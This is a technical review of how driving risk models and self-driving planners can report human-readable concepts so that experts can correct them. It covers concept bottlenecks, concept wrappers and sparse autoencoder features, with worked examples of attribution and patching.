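# Refining driving risk models with expert feedback on concept activations

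## Risk models, concepts and expert correction

A driving risk model estimates the likelihood that a traffic scene, or a self-driving car's possible path through it, will end in a collision or another dangerous event. Most models output only a number, but some also report the factors behind it in terms that a person can check against the road. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) describes a test car that kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, as one of the engineers recounts in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026). But the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, was reporting "approaching stopped vehicle" when there was no stopped vehicle.

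Concept activations give an expert something specific to disagree with. A risk score of 0.54 on its own can only seem too high or too low, but anyone looking through the windscreen can tell if an activation of 0.9 for "stopped vehicle ahead" is wrong.

### What a risk model predicts

Many risk models use dashcam video. *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation* (Guan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual setup, in which the model gives a probability of an accident for every frame. It issues an alert at the first frame where that probability reaches a fixed threshold, and the time between the alert and the crash measures how early the warning came.

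This leaves open what number the model should aim at in the seconds before a crash. Most earlier work trains on a yes-or-no label. Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, add a target that stays at 0 until two seconds before impact and then climbs towards 1:

r = (1 − e^(−ατ)) / (1 − e^(−α))

Here τ is the share of those two seconds that has passed, and α sets how steeply the curve rises. With their choice of α = 3, the target is already about 0.82 one second before the crash. With false alarms capped at 10% on CAP, a large collection of accident videos, their model warned an average of 1.1 seconds before the accident, compared with 0.9 seconds for the best earlier method.

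Scores of this kind depend on the mix of clips in the training data, so they should not be read as the chance of crashing on an ordinary drive. According to *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026), the public collision dataset from the dashcam company Nexar holds 750 harmless clips and 750 dangerous ones, of which 400 show collisions and 350 show near misses. Dangerous scenes are much rarer in ordinary driving. A model trained on this mixture can rank scenes well, but a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of a crash, and somebody has to choose the alarm threshold separately. Nexar's own system, BADAS-2.0, normally uses a threshold of 0.75, as Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Beep*. The system processes two seconds of video with a 300-million-parameter network that Meta had pre-trained on general video,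 and outputs a single collision probability.

A planner meets risk in a different form, because it has to compare paths that the car has not yet driven. *MomADv2* (2026) describes the scheme behind NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests planners on recorded traffic: simulate each candidate path, score it, and keep the one with the highest score. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula for the first version of the benchmark:

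score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for "no at-fault collision", DAC for staying inside the drivable area, TTC for time-to-collision, EP for progress along the route, and C for comfort. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), NC drops to 0 if the car is at fault for hitting another road user, and to 0.5 if it hits a static object. TTC drops to 0 if the car, projected forward for one second at constant speed and heading from any point on the path, would cause a collision. A path with full marks except for progress of 0.8 scores 11/12, or about 0.92. If it also fails the time-to-collision check, it scores 0.5, and if it runs into a cyclist, it scores 0 whatever its other marks. The second version adds driving direction and traffic lights to the factors that can cut the whole score, and it waives any component on which the recorded human driver also scored 0.

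The benchmark can compute all this because it has data on where the other vehicles went. A car on the road lacks this data, so recent planners learn to estimate the components. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), for example, trains separate output layers on them, including one for driving direction.

These named components describe what would happen if the vehicle followed a path, but they don't explain what the planner is reacting to. If the estimated time-to-collision is 0, the planner could be reacting to a real lorry or to a cone it has mistaken for one.

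Vision-language models, which are language models that also take in images, express risk in a third form, as sentences. The model that Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) present in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* takes five frames as input and generates a description of the scene, a visible warning sign, the hidden danger it suggests, and what the car should do. For example, a leading car's brake lights might suggest an obstacle farther ahead, so the car should slow down and keep to its lane.

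### Concept activations, heat maps and written reasons

Goldshmidt and colleagues list as a weakness of their first system that it gave only a score, so nobody could tell which object had set off an alert. They added two remedies that are common in the field.

The first is a heat map. Networks of this type use attention weights, numbers that set how much each patch of the video contributes to the next stage of processing. Goldshmidt and colleagues took these weights from the later layers, counted recent frames more heavily, averaged the result into a 16-by-16 grid and stretched it over the picture. They then checked whether the brightest point fell inside the box that annotators had drawn around the danger. It did in 52% of 1,894 clips for the full-size model and in 72% for a smaller one, compared with 11.5% by chance. The map therefore often shows where the danger is, but not what the model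 has detected there. A bright patch over a parked van could mean that the model has taken the van for an obstacle in the lane, or that it has picked up a child about to step out from behind it. The map contains nothing an expert could change to correct a wrong reading.

The other remedy is a written reason from a separate vision-language model, which the company fine-tuned on annotators' descriptions. This model receives the frame with the highest risk and produces one sentence about the hazard and a command of two to four words. The command matched the reference in 43.6% of test cases, up from 12.2% before fine-tuning. The test is harsh because it counts an equally good command in other words as a miss. A more serious problem for correction is that a different network writes the sentence after the risk score is computed, so deleting the sentence would not change the score.

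The model of Liu and colleagues writes down the danger before the action, so its words may well shape the action rather than justify it afterwards, though no fixed rule links the two. The words can also be unfounded. Their best model scored 0.261 after training on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the scene supports every claim about risk, with another language model as the judge. In *UniDrive*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that explanations can sound reasonable without precise visual evidence, so their system draws a box around the object it is describing. The box helps a reader check the explanation but gives them no way to adjust the model.

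A concept activation is one number, often between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), for one factor with a fixed name. It contains less than a map or a sentence, with no location and no argument, but it is part of the calculation. In the planner from the cone case, the last stage has to use the concepts when it chooses what the car does next, as MIT News explains in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026), so changing the number can change the output. The architecture alone does not guarantee that the number tracks the factor in its label.

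### The concept bottleneck model

The standard design with this property is the concept bottleneck model. A concept encoder g turns the input x, such as a video clip, into a short list of concept activations, and a predictor f turns that list into the output. The whole model is f(g(x)), so the input affects the output only through the list.

The name comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), who worked with knee x-rays and photographs of birds. Kumar and colleagues had already used the idea for face recognition in 2009, and Lampert and colleagues used it to identify animals the same year, but networks that went straight from pixels to answer soon became more accurate than both. Koh and colleagues showed that one could turn an ordinary deep network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to the number of concepts and training that layer to match human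 labels. They also put much more emphasis than the earlier work on letting a person edit a concept and see how the answer changes.

They compared several ways of training the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns to predict those labels, and the two meet only when the model is in use. At that point f receives estimates with errors of a kind it has never seen. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's actual outputs, so that f can adapt to the mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

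error on the output + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ shrinks to zero the model turns into an ordinary network with no obligation to its labels, and as λ grows it approaches the sequential version. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, still use the same division, with activations between 0 and 1 and a predictor that simply weights and adds them.

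On the x-rays, all three versions of the bottleneck model had a slightly lower error than the ordinary network. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on the birds, with 200 species and 112 attributes. The models trained independently or sequentially misidentified about 24% of the pictures and the jointly trained model 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. One plausible reason for the difference is that radiologists use the same x-ray concepts to assign the grade that the model has to predict, so the list leaves out little that matters. A driving model whose list lacks an important hazard will probably lose more accuracy. Joint training recovered most of the loss on the birds, but it did so by letting the concept activations shift in whatever direction helped the final answer, which an expert who means to read those activations literally may not want.

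Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the concepts from an ordinary network after training, using simple linear readouts of its activations. These readouts were wrong 9.3% of the time for the bird attributes, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Similarly, a network may not represent "stopped vehicle" clearly if it wasn't trained on that concept.

An invented driving model makes the arithmetic concrete. It has four concepts, and its predictor is

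risk = sigmoid(−3 + 2.0 × pedestrian near lane + 2.5 × stopped vehicle ahead + 0.5 × wet road + 1.0 × parked cars along the street)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The model raises an alert when the risk exceeds 0.12. All these numbers, and the activations below, are fictitious.

Suppose that, for a street scene, the encoder returns 0.1 for the pedestrian, 0.9 for the stopped vehicle, 0.2 for the wet road and 0.6 for the parked cars. The terms are 0.2, 2.25, 0.1 and 0.6. Adding them to the −3 gives 0.15, and the sigmoid of 0.15 is about 0.54, far above the alert line. With all four concepts at zero, the risk would be about 0.05. For a street lined with parked cars and nothing else, it would be 0.119, just below the alert line.

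Editing one of these activations changes the model's estimate but not the street itself. Koh and colleagues stress the same distinction and add that a concept can be useful without causing the outcome. Swelling does not cause arthritis but is associated with it, so correcting the value for swelling can improve the predicted arthritis grade. Wet road and parked cars could help estimate driving risk in the same way.

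### What feedback can change, and who gives it

Suppose a traffic cone leads a risk model to give the concept "stopped vehicle" an activation of 0.9 when the lane ahead is empty. An expert can replace the 0.9 and have the risk recomputed, which corrects that one prediction. Engineers can instead change the weights, the concepts or the training data so that the model does not make the same mistake with the next cone. The software may also stay the same while the person supervising the car starts to behave differently.

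The planner tests by Kenny and colleagues mostly concern that last kind of change. In one test, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, and the safety driver took this for good driving. The concepts indicated that the experimental planner was not acting on the cyclist and that a backup braking system was stopping the car. The driver became more cautious, which made the track test safer but left the planner no better at detecting cyclists. MIT News mentions that engineers could use such information to repair the model. Tomov goes further and writes that the explanation eventually helped the team resolve the cone fault, though he does not describe the repair. An improvement in people's ability to predict a car's behaviour should not count as evidence that the car's own predictions have improved.

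Different kinds of expert see and know different things about the same event. Kenny and colleagues had a safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher in the car. The driver knows how this vehicle usually behaves and sees the scene as it unfolds, but if a warning arrives only a second or so before a crash, the driver has time to brake and hardly any time to edit a number. A test engineer can go through the recording later and knows which parts of the software could have produced the behaviour.

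Crash analysts work backwards from a known outcome. For Liu and colleagues' dataset, two experts per scenario recorded the visible warning sign, the hazard that followed and the causal link between them. Language models then drafted the detailed annotations, and experts audited 10% of these. Guan and colleagues used 573 accident reports that companies testing self-driving cars had to file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They had a language model write harmless counterparts, and human reviewers looked for reports that made no sense, such as ones describing fast driving in fog.

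Among the experts who correct risk models, annotators see the most material but have the least context. At Nexar, an earlier model searches millions of drives for clips that look dangerous, and professional annotators confirm or reject each one. The model's confident false alarms go back into training as examples of harmless driving. Through this form of expert correction, the training set grew from 40,000 to 178,500 labelled videos, a scale that no safety driver could match. But the next model learns from a rejected clip only that the risk estimate was too high. Even if the annotator saw that the "stopped vehicle" was a cone, a yes-or-no label on the whole clip cannot record that.

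## How a driving model is made to report concepts

An annotator can mark "stopped vehicle" as wrong only if the model has a number for that concept. Engineers can design a driving model around a list of concepts from the start, fit a concept layer to an existing planner, or search a planner's internal numbers for features and name them afterwards. These approaches differ in how much labelling they need, who writes the list of concepts, and what happens to a hazard that nobody thought to list.

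### Bottlenecks built in from the start

Training a model with a built-in bottleneck requires examples that include the input, the correct concepts and the correct output. Most work on such models has dealt with classifying single images. A driving model must also account for change over time, since "close to cyclist" calls for a different response when the gap is closing than when it is opening. Labelling is also more expensive for driving, because annotators must label many successive frames and go through them all again whenever a concept is added.

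Existing vision models can do part of this work. One model finds the objects named in a text prompt, another traces their outlines, and simple rules turn the results into concept labels. For example, a rule could assign the label "pedestrian in lane" when a person's outline overlaps the lane. When the list of concepts changes, engineers rerun the software instead of hiring annotators again. But the vision models' mistakes end up in the labels, so if the detector mistakes cones for cars, the driving model learns that cones are stopped vehicles.

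The early driving versions mostly tried to work around the fixed list. In 2022, Sawada and Nakamura added unsupervised concepts to the labelled ones on driving scenes. The model learns these extra concepts during training, so they can capture useful information that the list leaves out. However, an unsupervised concept has no name for an expert to check it against, so experts can't correct the part of the prediction that depends on it as they can with labelled concepts.

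In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues used written descriptions as concepts. Their model scores how well each description matches the video, then predicts steering and the distance to the vehicle ahead from those scores. Adding a concept takes little more than writing another phrase, but a match between a picture and a phrase is less reliable than a label someone has checked for that scene. For example, a street with a parked bicycle might match "close to cyclist" quite well. The bottleneck published with the DAAD-X dataset in 2025 also works on video, but it predicts a human driver's next manoeuvre, so its concepts help explain what a person is about to do rather than what a planner has computed.

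All of these models have to learn their task through the concepts. A company that already has a working planner would have to replace it with a new model, test that model from the beginning, and accept any loss of accuracy from the bottleneck. It would also learn nothing about the old planner's faults from explanations of the new model.

### The concept wrapper

Kenny and colleagues, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, used the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in the cone and cyclist tests. CW-Net leaves most of an existing planner unchanged.

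In the original planner, a scene encoder condenses data from the car's cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, into an internal summary of the surroundings. For each candidate path, the planner then produces a trajectory embedding, a list of numbers that together describe the path in that scene but have no meaning individually. A final layer turns the embedding into a reward, and the car follows the path with the highest reward.

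Kenny and colleagues replaced that final layer with two new parts. A concept classifier takes the trajectory embedding and computes an activation for each concept, and a new reward layer computes the reward from those activations. Training changes only these two parts and aims to reduce two losses. The concept loss measures how much the activations disagree with the labels, and the imitation loss measures how much the wrapped planner's decisions differ from the original's.

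The imitation loss makes the wrapper suitable for finding faults, because the wrapper must reproduce the old planner's mistakes to help explain them. Tomov describes that planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". If the new reward layer had learned only from good driving, it might have avoided some of these mistakes, and its concepts would have explained a better planner than the one on the test track.

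The labels came from millions of driving scenes. The 2024 preprint mentions between 70.5 and 423 million training examples, while MIT News, reporting on the version published in *Nature* in September 2026, gives 130 million, with several labelled concepts in each scene. Software presumably assigned most of the labels, since one person spending five seconds on each scene would need about 90 years of full-time work to label 130 million.

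In the preprint, the wrapped planner's driving metrics stayed within 1% of the original planner's in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. Tomov also reports a difference of less than 1%, but describes it as a comparison with leading driving algorithms. An average over many scenes can stay the same while a few rare ones get worse, so this is better evidence about ordinary traffic than about unusual hazards.

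The concept reports were much less accurate. The preprint gives an average accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% (the share of reports that are right) and a recall of 77% (the share of real cases that the classifier catches). If a single concept had these average scores, then for every 100 scenes containing it, the classifier would report it correctly in 77 and would also report it wrongly in about 260 other scenes. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.31 out of a possible 1.

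MIT News writes that the large dataset enables CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but gives no accuracy figure. The published version may well be more accurate than the preprint, but it would have to be much more accurate before an expert could treat a reported concept as a fact about the road.

A planner that compares paths only through such poor concepts can still drive almost as before, perhaps partly because the reward layer receives the activations themselves rather than a yes or no for each concept. A difference between 0.55 and 0.60 can affect the choice of path even if both values count as "present" and both are wrong. Activations can therefore carry information unrelated to their labels, which is the problem of leakage. Some of the false alarms may also be mistakes in the labels, especially if software assigned them.

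The explanations can be faithful despite low precision. When the wrapped planner stopped for a vehicle that did not exist, the high activation did not match the road, but it did reflect what the planner's output depended on. An engineer can use such an activation to find the cause of a stop, though an annotator who wants to know what was in the street should look at the video.

### Training each concept to have its own effect

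The wrapper ensures that the concepts as a group determine the reward, but not that each active concept contributes to it. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which comes partly from the same MIT group, gives the example of a "passenger pickup" concept that is active while the car does something unrelated to any passenger. It presents a successor, CCW-Net, with extra losses meant to prevent this.

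CCW-Net also starts from a frozen model, but it represents each concept as a vector, a short list of numbers, instead of a single activation. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode details such as how sharp a left turn is. The output layer has no constant term, and a vector of length zero adds nothing to the output.

The new losses depend on switching concepts on and off. For example, a hypothetical planner that outputs only braking force might brake at 0.1 when every concept is set to zero. Switching on only "stopped vehicle" raises the force by 0.4, and switching on only "wet road" raises it by 0.1. Both concepts are present in the current scene.

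Rountree and colleagues' first requirement, sufficiency, is that the starting value plus the separate contributions of the active concepts should equal what an expert driver would do. Here the sum is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the loss is zero if the expert also brakes at 0.6. Independence requires the separate contributions to add up to the combined effect. If the planner braked at 0.8 with both concepts active, training would penalise the extra 0.2, which belongs to neither concept alone.

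The necessity requirement applies to concepts that are absent from a scene. Training replaces an absent concept's vector with a plausible "present" version and penalises any change in the output. A separate generative model, fitted to the wrapper's own concept vectors, supplies the replacement, because nobody can observe how a missing concept would have looked in that scene. Training therefore starts with the ordinary task and concept losses, pauses to fit the generative model, then adds the new requirements.

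These rules should make it easier to credit an output to particular concepts, but they are less suited to estimating risk and correcting the model. A wet road matters more when a pedestrian is about to step out, because the car needs longer to stop, and the independence loss discourages such combined effects. An optional fourth loss also requires each active concept to carry at least an equal share of the total effect. In the braking example the total effect is 0.5, so "wet road" would have to contribute 0.25 instead of 0.1 just because two concepts are active. The necessity rule could also weaken a correction in which an expert switches on a hazard that the model has missed, because that change closely resembles the replacements that training has taught the output layer to ignore.

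The tests so far also differ considerably from driving on a public road. One uses a simulated aircraft following another in formation, with four concepts such as "climb" and "dive", and another uses the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. The driving test is CarRacing, a simple video game on an empty track, where the concepts are "left", "right" and "straight" and exactly one applies at any time. These concepts are nearly the same as the steering output, so they would not help anybody find a phantom vehicle.

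### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Unlike a concept wrapper, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts or labels for each one until after training. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) fitted sparse autoencoders to GTRS and iPad, two planners that score candidate paths on the NAVSIM benchmark.

Networks often store more features than they have internal numbers, so each number takes part in several unrelated features and means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull them apart. Its encoder rewrites the planner's numbers x as a list of feature activations z, of which only a few may differ from zero, and its decoder uses that list to produce a reconstruction x̂ of the original numbers. Each feature stands for a fixed direction, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the activations. The planner itself stays frozen, and training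 reduces the average reconstruction error over N examples:

(1/N) × Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

In the versions that worked best, a top-k rule enforces sparsity by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. Suppose the planner's layer held only two numbers, 3.0 and 2.2, and the autoencoder had three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). The encoder gives A an activation of 1.0, B 0.2 and C 2.0. With k = 2, the rule keeps A and C and drops B. The decoder then computes 1.0 × (1, 0) + 2.0 × (1, 1) = (3.0, 2.0), and the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to keep such errors small across the whole dataset.

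Some features may never make it into the top k, and a feature that never activates is not trained. Motzkus and Bernhard added a term that raises the values of inactive features before the selection, giving them a chance of being kept.

The choice of layer affects what the features can describe. Motzkus and Bernhard looked for a layer that summarises everything the planner takes in, that the planner uses for its scores, and that has a moderate size, about 256 numbers per path. They chose the layer directly before the scoring stage, close to where CW-Net attaches its concept classifier. The features there belong to a candidate path in a scene, so going straight on and turning left at the same junction can activate different features.

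The table shows their results on GTRS for several autoencoder sizes with the top-k rule. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the original numbers that survives reconstruction, where 1 is a perfect copy. The motion match measures how closely single features follow the car's speed, acceleration and route command, where 1 is also the best value. The driving score is the extended NAVSIM score with the autoencoder in place.

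| Features | Active at once (k) | Explained variance | Motion match | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 0.965 | 0.710 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 0.981 | 0.757 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.845 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 0.990 | 0.801 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 0.552 |

Motzkus and Bernhard chose the autoencoder with 256 features. It gave the best reconstruction and the best motion match of the five versions, and none of its features was permanently inactive. It lowered the driving score by about 5% from the 0.524 that GTRS scored without an autoencoder. The larger versions spread information about the car's own motion over more features, and Motzkus and Bernhard also saw a greater risk that those features would memorise particular recordings.

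Good reconstruction did not guarantee good driving. The version with 128 features preserved 98% of the variance, yet the driving score fell by a fifth. The largest version drove better than the planner it was meant to copy, although it reconstructed slightly less accurately than the 256-feature version. There is no obvious reason for copying errors to improve driving, so differences of a few hundredths in driving score may be a poor measure of feature quality. This matters for any later claim that switching some features off improves the planner.

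The chosen autoencoder is also not very sparse. It has 256 features, no more than the number of values in a layer of the recommended size, and up to 64 of them can be active for each candidate path. Autoencoders for language models usually have many times more features than the layer has values. Motzkus and Bernhard found that their vision-based planners needed a much smaller expansion, and they suspected that an autoencoder with too many features would memorise scenes, since the recordings cover a limited number of them.

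Memorisation may also explain why the archetypal autoencoder variant failed. It builds every feature as a mixture of real examples, so that each feature resembles a typical case from the data. With 1,024 features, it preserved only 87% of the variance and had a driving score of 0.151. NAVSIM contains several moments from the same drives and scenes from the same places on different dates, so a "typical case" can easily be one particular street.

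### Giving the features names

An autoencoder outputs a set of numbered features, and people have to work out what each one means. They usually start by collecting the scenes where a feature activates most strongly and looking for what those scenes have in common. Alternatively, they can collect the scenes where the feature contributes most to the path's score. The results can differ, because a feature can be strongly active without much affecting the choice of path.

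To avoid doing this hundreds of times, Motzkus and Bernhard grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes and examined each group as a whole. One group concerned junctions and lane markings, another following other road users, and another straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. A person writing a concept list would probably have included "car ahead" only once and not thought of colour.

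Heat maps provide a further clue to what a feature represents. Concept relevance propagation traces the score of the chosen path back through a single feature to the camera image and highlights the pixels that contributed. GTRS receives images from two moments side by side, and in one scene the maps for two features both highlighted the car in front, one at the earlier moment and the other at the later. This suggested that the planner had separate features for the two positions. The maps can also mislead, because a feature may represent something with no location, such as the weather, the lighting or the layout of the whole scene, or it may follow the car's speed and have little to do with the image. In GTRS, the image-processing layers also produced strong highlights in the middle of the picture that could hide the real signal.

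Removing an input and checking which features change is a more direct test. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera from the iPad planner, no activations changed. The planner had apparently learned to drive without it, at least on this data. A concept such as "vehicle approaching from behind" would have been hard to train on this planner, however good the labels were.

Even with these methods, a feature's name is still a guess about how the feature behaves in scenes nobody has looked at. For example, one feature responds to yellow road markings at left turns. An expert could call it "yellow marking" or "left turn possible", and both names would fit the strongest examples, but only one could be right at roadworks with yellow lines and nowhere to turn. The motion match checks features against known values, but only for the car's own movement and route command. Motzkus and Bernhard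 report no similar test for "car ahead" or "junction", and they warn that a complete dictionary with a clear meaning for every feature is generally unachievable.

### When the list lacks a hazard

The constructions put the human work at different stages, as the table shows.

| | Built-in bottleneck | Concept wrapper | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Annotators, vision models or text descriptions | Labelled driving scenes | None during training; people name features afterwards |
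| Who chooses the concepts | Designers, before the model exists | Designers, for an existing planner | Training finds the features; people choose which to name |
| Does the output depend on them? | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the autoencoder stays in place |
| Effect on driving | Depends on how complete the list is | Within 1% in simulation (CW-Net) | Score of 0.497 instead of 0.524 (GTRS) |

No list of concepts covers everything that can lie in a road. In the invented risk model with four concepts, a mattress on an otherwise empty road matches none of them. If the encoder responds only to those concepts, all four activations stay at zero and the risk is about 0.05, below the alert line of 0.12. The model then gives no alert for the mattress, and the expert has no activation to correct.

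Joint training could cause a less obvious failure. Because the encoder also learns from errors in the final output, it may start to give mattresses an activation of 0.6 for "stopped vehicle ahead". The risk is then the sigmoid of −3 + 2.5 × 0.6, or about 0.18, which correctly triggers an alert. An expert who sees no vehicle and sets the activation to 0 would cancel a justified alert.

The same thing can happen in a wrapper, because the imitation loss rewards any activation that makes the wrapped planner brake where the original did. But engineers can compare the wrapped planner with the original. If the original brakes for the mattress and the wrapped version does not, the concepts are missing information that the original used. Engineers can then label a new concept and retrain only the two added parts, while a built-in bottleneck may need retraining from end to end. When both versions brake,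 the comparison can't show whether the wrong concept made the wrapped version brake. CCW-Net doesn't solve this problem either, because Rountree and colleagues assume that the list of concepts covers the key factors behind the output.

With an autoencoder, the planner may have a mattress feature that nobody has named but that more inspection could find, or the autoencoder may never have learned one. Its loss averages error over all recordings, so the reconstruction can omit a hazard that appears in only a few of them with little change in explained variance. The scoring stage then receives a scene without the mattress, and the planner could perform worse than it did before the autoencoder was added.

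## How an expert finds which concepts drove a prediction

In the invented risk model, each concept contributes its weight times its activation, so its share of the total is easy to calculate. In the street scene, the stopped vehicle contributes 2.25 of the total of 3.15, or 71%. Without it, the risk would be about 0.11, too low for an alert. An expert with time to check only one concept against the road should check this one.

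Ranking the concepts by activation alone can give a different order from ranking them by contribution. The wet road, at 0.2, is twice as active as the pedestrian, at 0.1, but contributes half as much because its weight is only a quarter as large. Even a soaked road with an activation of 1 would contribute no more than a stopped vehicle with an activation of 0.2. Tomov describes a dashboard in the Motional car that lists the concepts occurring at each moment. Such a list shows which concepts are active, but an engineer would have to work out separately how much each one contributed.

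### Choosing a baseline

Multiplying weight by activation compares the scene with one in which every concept is at zero. That is only one possible comparison. An engineer might instead want to know why this moment scored higher than the rest of the drive, and would then measure each activation from its usual value:

contribution = weight × (activation now − activation in the baseline)

The table shows the invented scene under both baselines. The usual activations are also invented, for a route where parked cars are common.

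| Concept | Weight | Activation now | Contribution compared with zero | Usual activation | Contribution compared with usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near lane | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.04 | 2.15 |
| Wet road | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Parked cars along the street | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Both calculations end at a risk of 0.54, but one starts from 0.05 and the other from 0.12. The stopped vehicle has the largest effect in both, while the parked cars raise the risk compared with an empty street and lower it slightly compared with this route's usual streets. A concept's contribution is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline.

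Some baselines describe scenes that can't exist. In the CarRacing game that Rountree and colleagues used, exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight" applies at any time, so setting all three to zero describes a road that neither turns nor goes straight. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its response may reveal little about ordinary driving. An average can have the same problem if a feature is nearly always either fully on or fully off. In their own measurements on this game, Rountree and colleagues took replacement values from similar test cases and combined them only in ways that occur in the data. This baseline is more realistic, but it requires enough similar cases, which rare hazards don't provide.

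### Patching features in a planner

In the invented model, contributions add up only before the sigmoid. Setting "parked cars" to zero lowers the risk by 0.15 when the stopped-vehicle concept is active, but by only 0.05 when that concept is also set to zero. In a planner with several layers of such nonlinear functions, a feature has no single weight that an engineer could look up, so Motzkus and Bernhard measured the influence of their autoencoder features by changing them or by estimating the effect of a change.

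The estimate, attribution patching, needs only the slope of a score at the current scene:

estimated influence = slope of the score with respect to the feature × (activation − average activation)

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features, so the method is fast. But it assumes that the risk score changes at a constant rate between the current activation and its usual value. For the stopped vehicle in the invented scene, the slope is 0.62 and the activation is 0.86 from its usual value, so the estimated influence is about 0.53. Replacing the activation with its usual value actually lowers the risk by 0.42, from 0.54 to 0.12. If all four concepts were fully active, the risk would be 0.95, on the flat upper part of the sigmoid. The estimate would then be 0.11, while the real change would be 0.31.

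Activation patching measures the effect of actually replacing a feature's value. Motzkus and Bernhard set one feature to its average over the dataset, recomputed the planner's scores and recorded the size of the change. They considered a full run of the network for every feature to be too much computation, so they used attribution patching to shortlist twice as many features as they wanted to keep and ran the exact test only on those. The exact test can correct an estimate that was too high, but it misses any feature left off the shortlist because its slope happened to be too flat.

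The last step, pruning, produces a short list of features for each score that GTRS outputs, such as progress or time-to-collision. For each score, Motzkus and Bernhard kept the features whose influence exceeded a fixed fraction of the strongest feature's influence. If the strongest feature changes the time-to-collision score by 0.30 and the fraction is one half, every feature that changes it by more than 0.15 stays. Because the cut-off is relative, even a score that hardly responds to any feature gets a list, so an expert should check the size of the influences before drawing conclusions from the connections.

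Averaging over scenes can also hide the fact that a feature has opposite effects in different scenes. The signed version of the influence takes the average size of the effect and attaches the sign of the average effect. Suppose a feature raises a score by 0.5 in half the scenes and lowers it by 0.4 in the others. The formula gives +0.45, as if the feature nearly always raised the score, when its average effect is only +0.05. To explain one prediction, an engineer needs the values for that scene.

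Motzkus and Bernhard used relevance propagation to analyze single scenes. This method splits the score of the chosen path among the features in proportion to what each contributes to the next layer. In one scene, the feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active, and a left turn was possible. But the planner was going straight, and the feature counted against that path. Someone who saw only the activation might have listed the markings among the reasons for going straight.

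How a score is defined can make this analysis harder. Unlike progress, which goes up when there is something to reward, traffic-light compliance is at its maximum when no traffic light is present. Such a high score reflects a lack of evidence for a violation, so there may be no active feature that explains it. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend examining the scenes with the lowest scores instead. They also suggest that future planners predict violations directly and then convert them into scores.

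### Scores that rest on correlations

Motzkus and Bernhard applied the whole procedure to the group of features that respond to a car ahead, using the ten scenes that activated each feature most. These features influenced every score that GTRS predicts, not only the collision scores. Some of this influence makes sense, because a car in front limits how far the planner can advance, and the lane it occupies is probably safe to drive in.

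The effect on traffic-light compliance is harder to defend. Feature 58, one of the "car ahead" features, affected that score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the recordings, in which a car close in front often means a queue at a junction. If they are right, the planner's compliance score depends partly on whether there is a queue. That would work in much of city traffic, but it would be least reliable when the car is the first to arrive at a red light.

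Patching feature 58 changes the traffic-light score, so the model's score does depend on that feature, at least in the scenes Motzkus and Bernhard used. The patching gives less support to the idea that this dependence comes from queues at junctions, which is an interpretation. Scenes with a close car and no junction, and scenes with a red light and no car, would test it, but they don't report such a comparison.

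The findings also depended on which path they examined. They first used the planner's top choices, which avoid hitting the car in front. When they repeated the analysis for paths that drive straight on and would probably cause a collision, the "car ahead" features influenced the time-to-collision and at-fault-collision scores much more strongly. An engineer who wants to understand why a planner rejected a path therefore has to analyse that path, because looking only at the chosen one could suggest that the planner makes little use of the car ahead when judging collisions.

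### Editing the picture

Patching shows what a feature does inside the model but not what in the street activates it. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. Their planner chooses among 50 candidate paths using a single front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route instruction. They trained sparse autoencoders on the planner's activations, then used an image-editing model to change one thing in the camera image, such as turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian. An object detector and a vision-language model kept the edits plausible. For example, pedestrians appeared only where there was a crossing. The motion and route inputs stayed the same, so any difference in the features had to come from the image.

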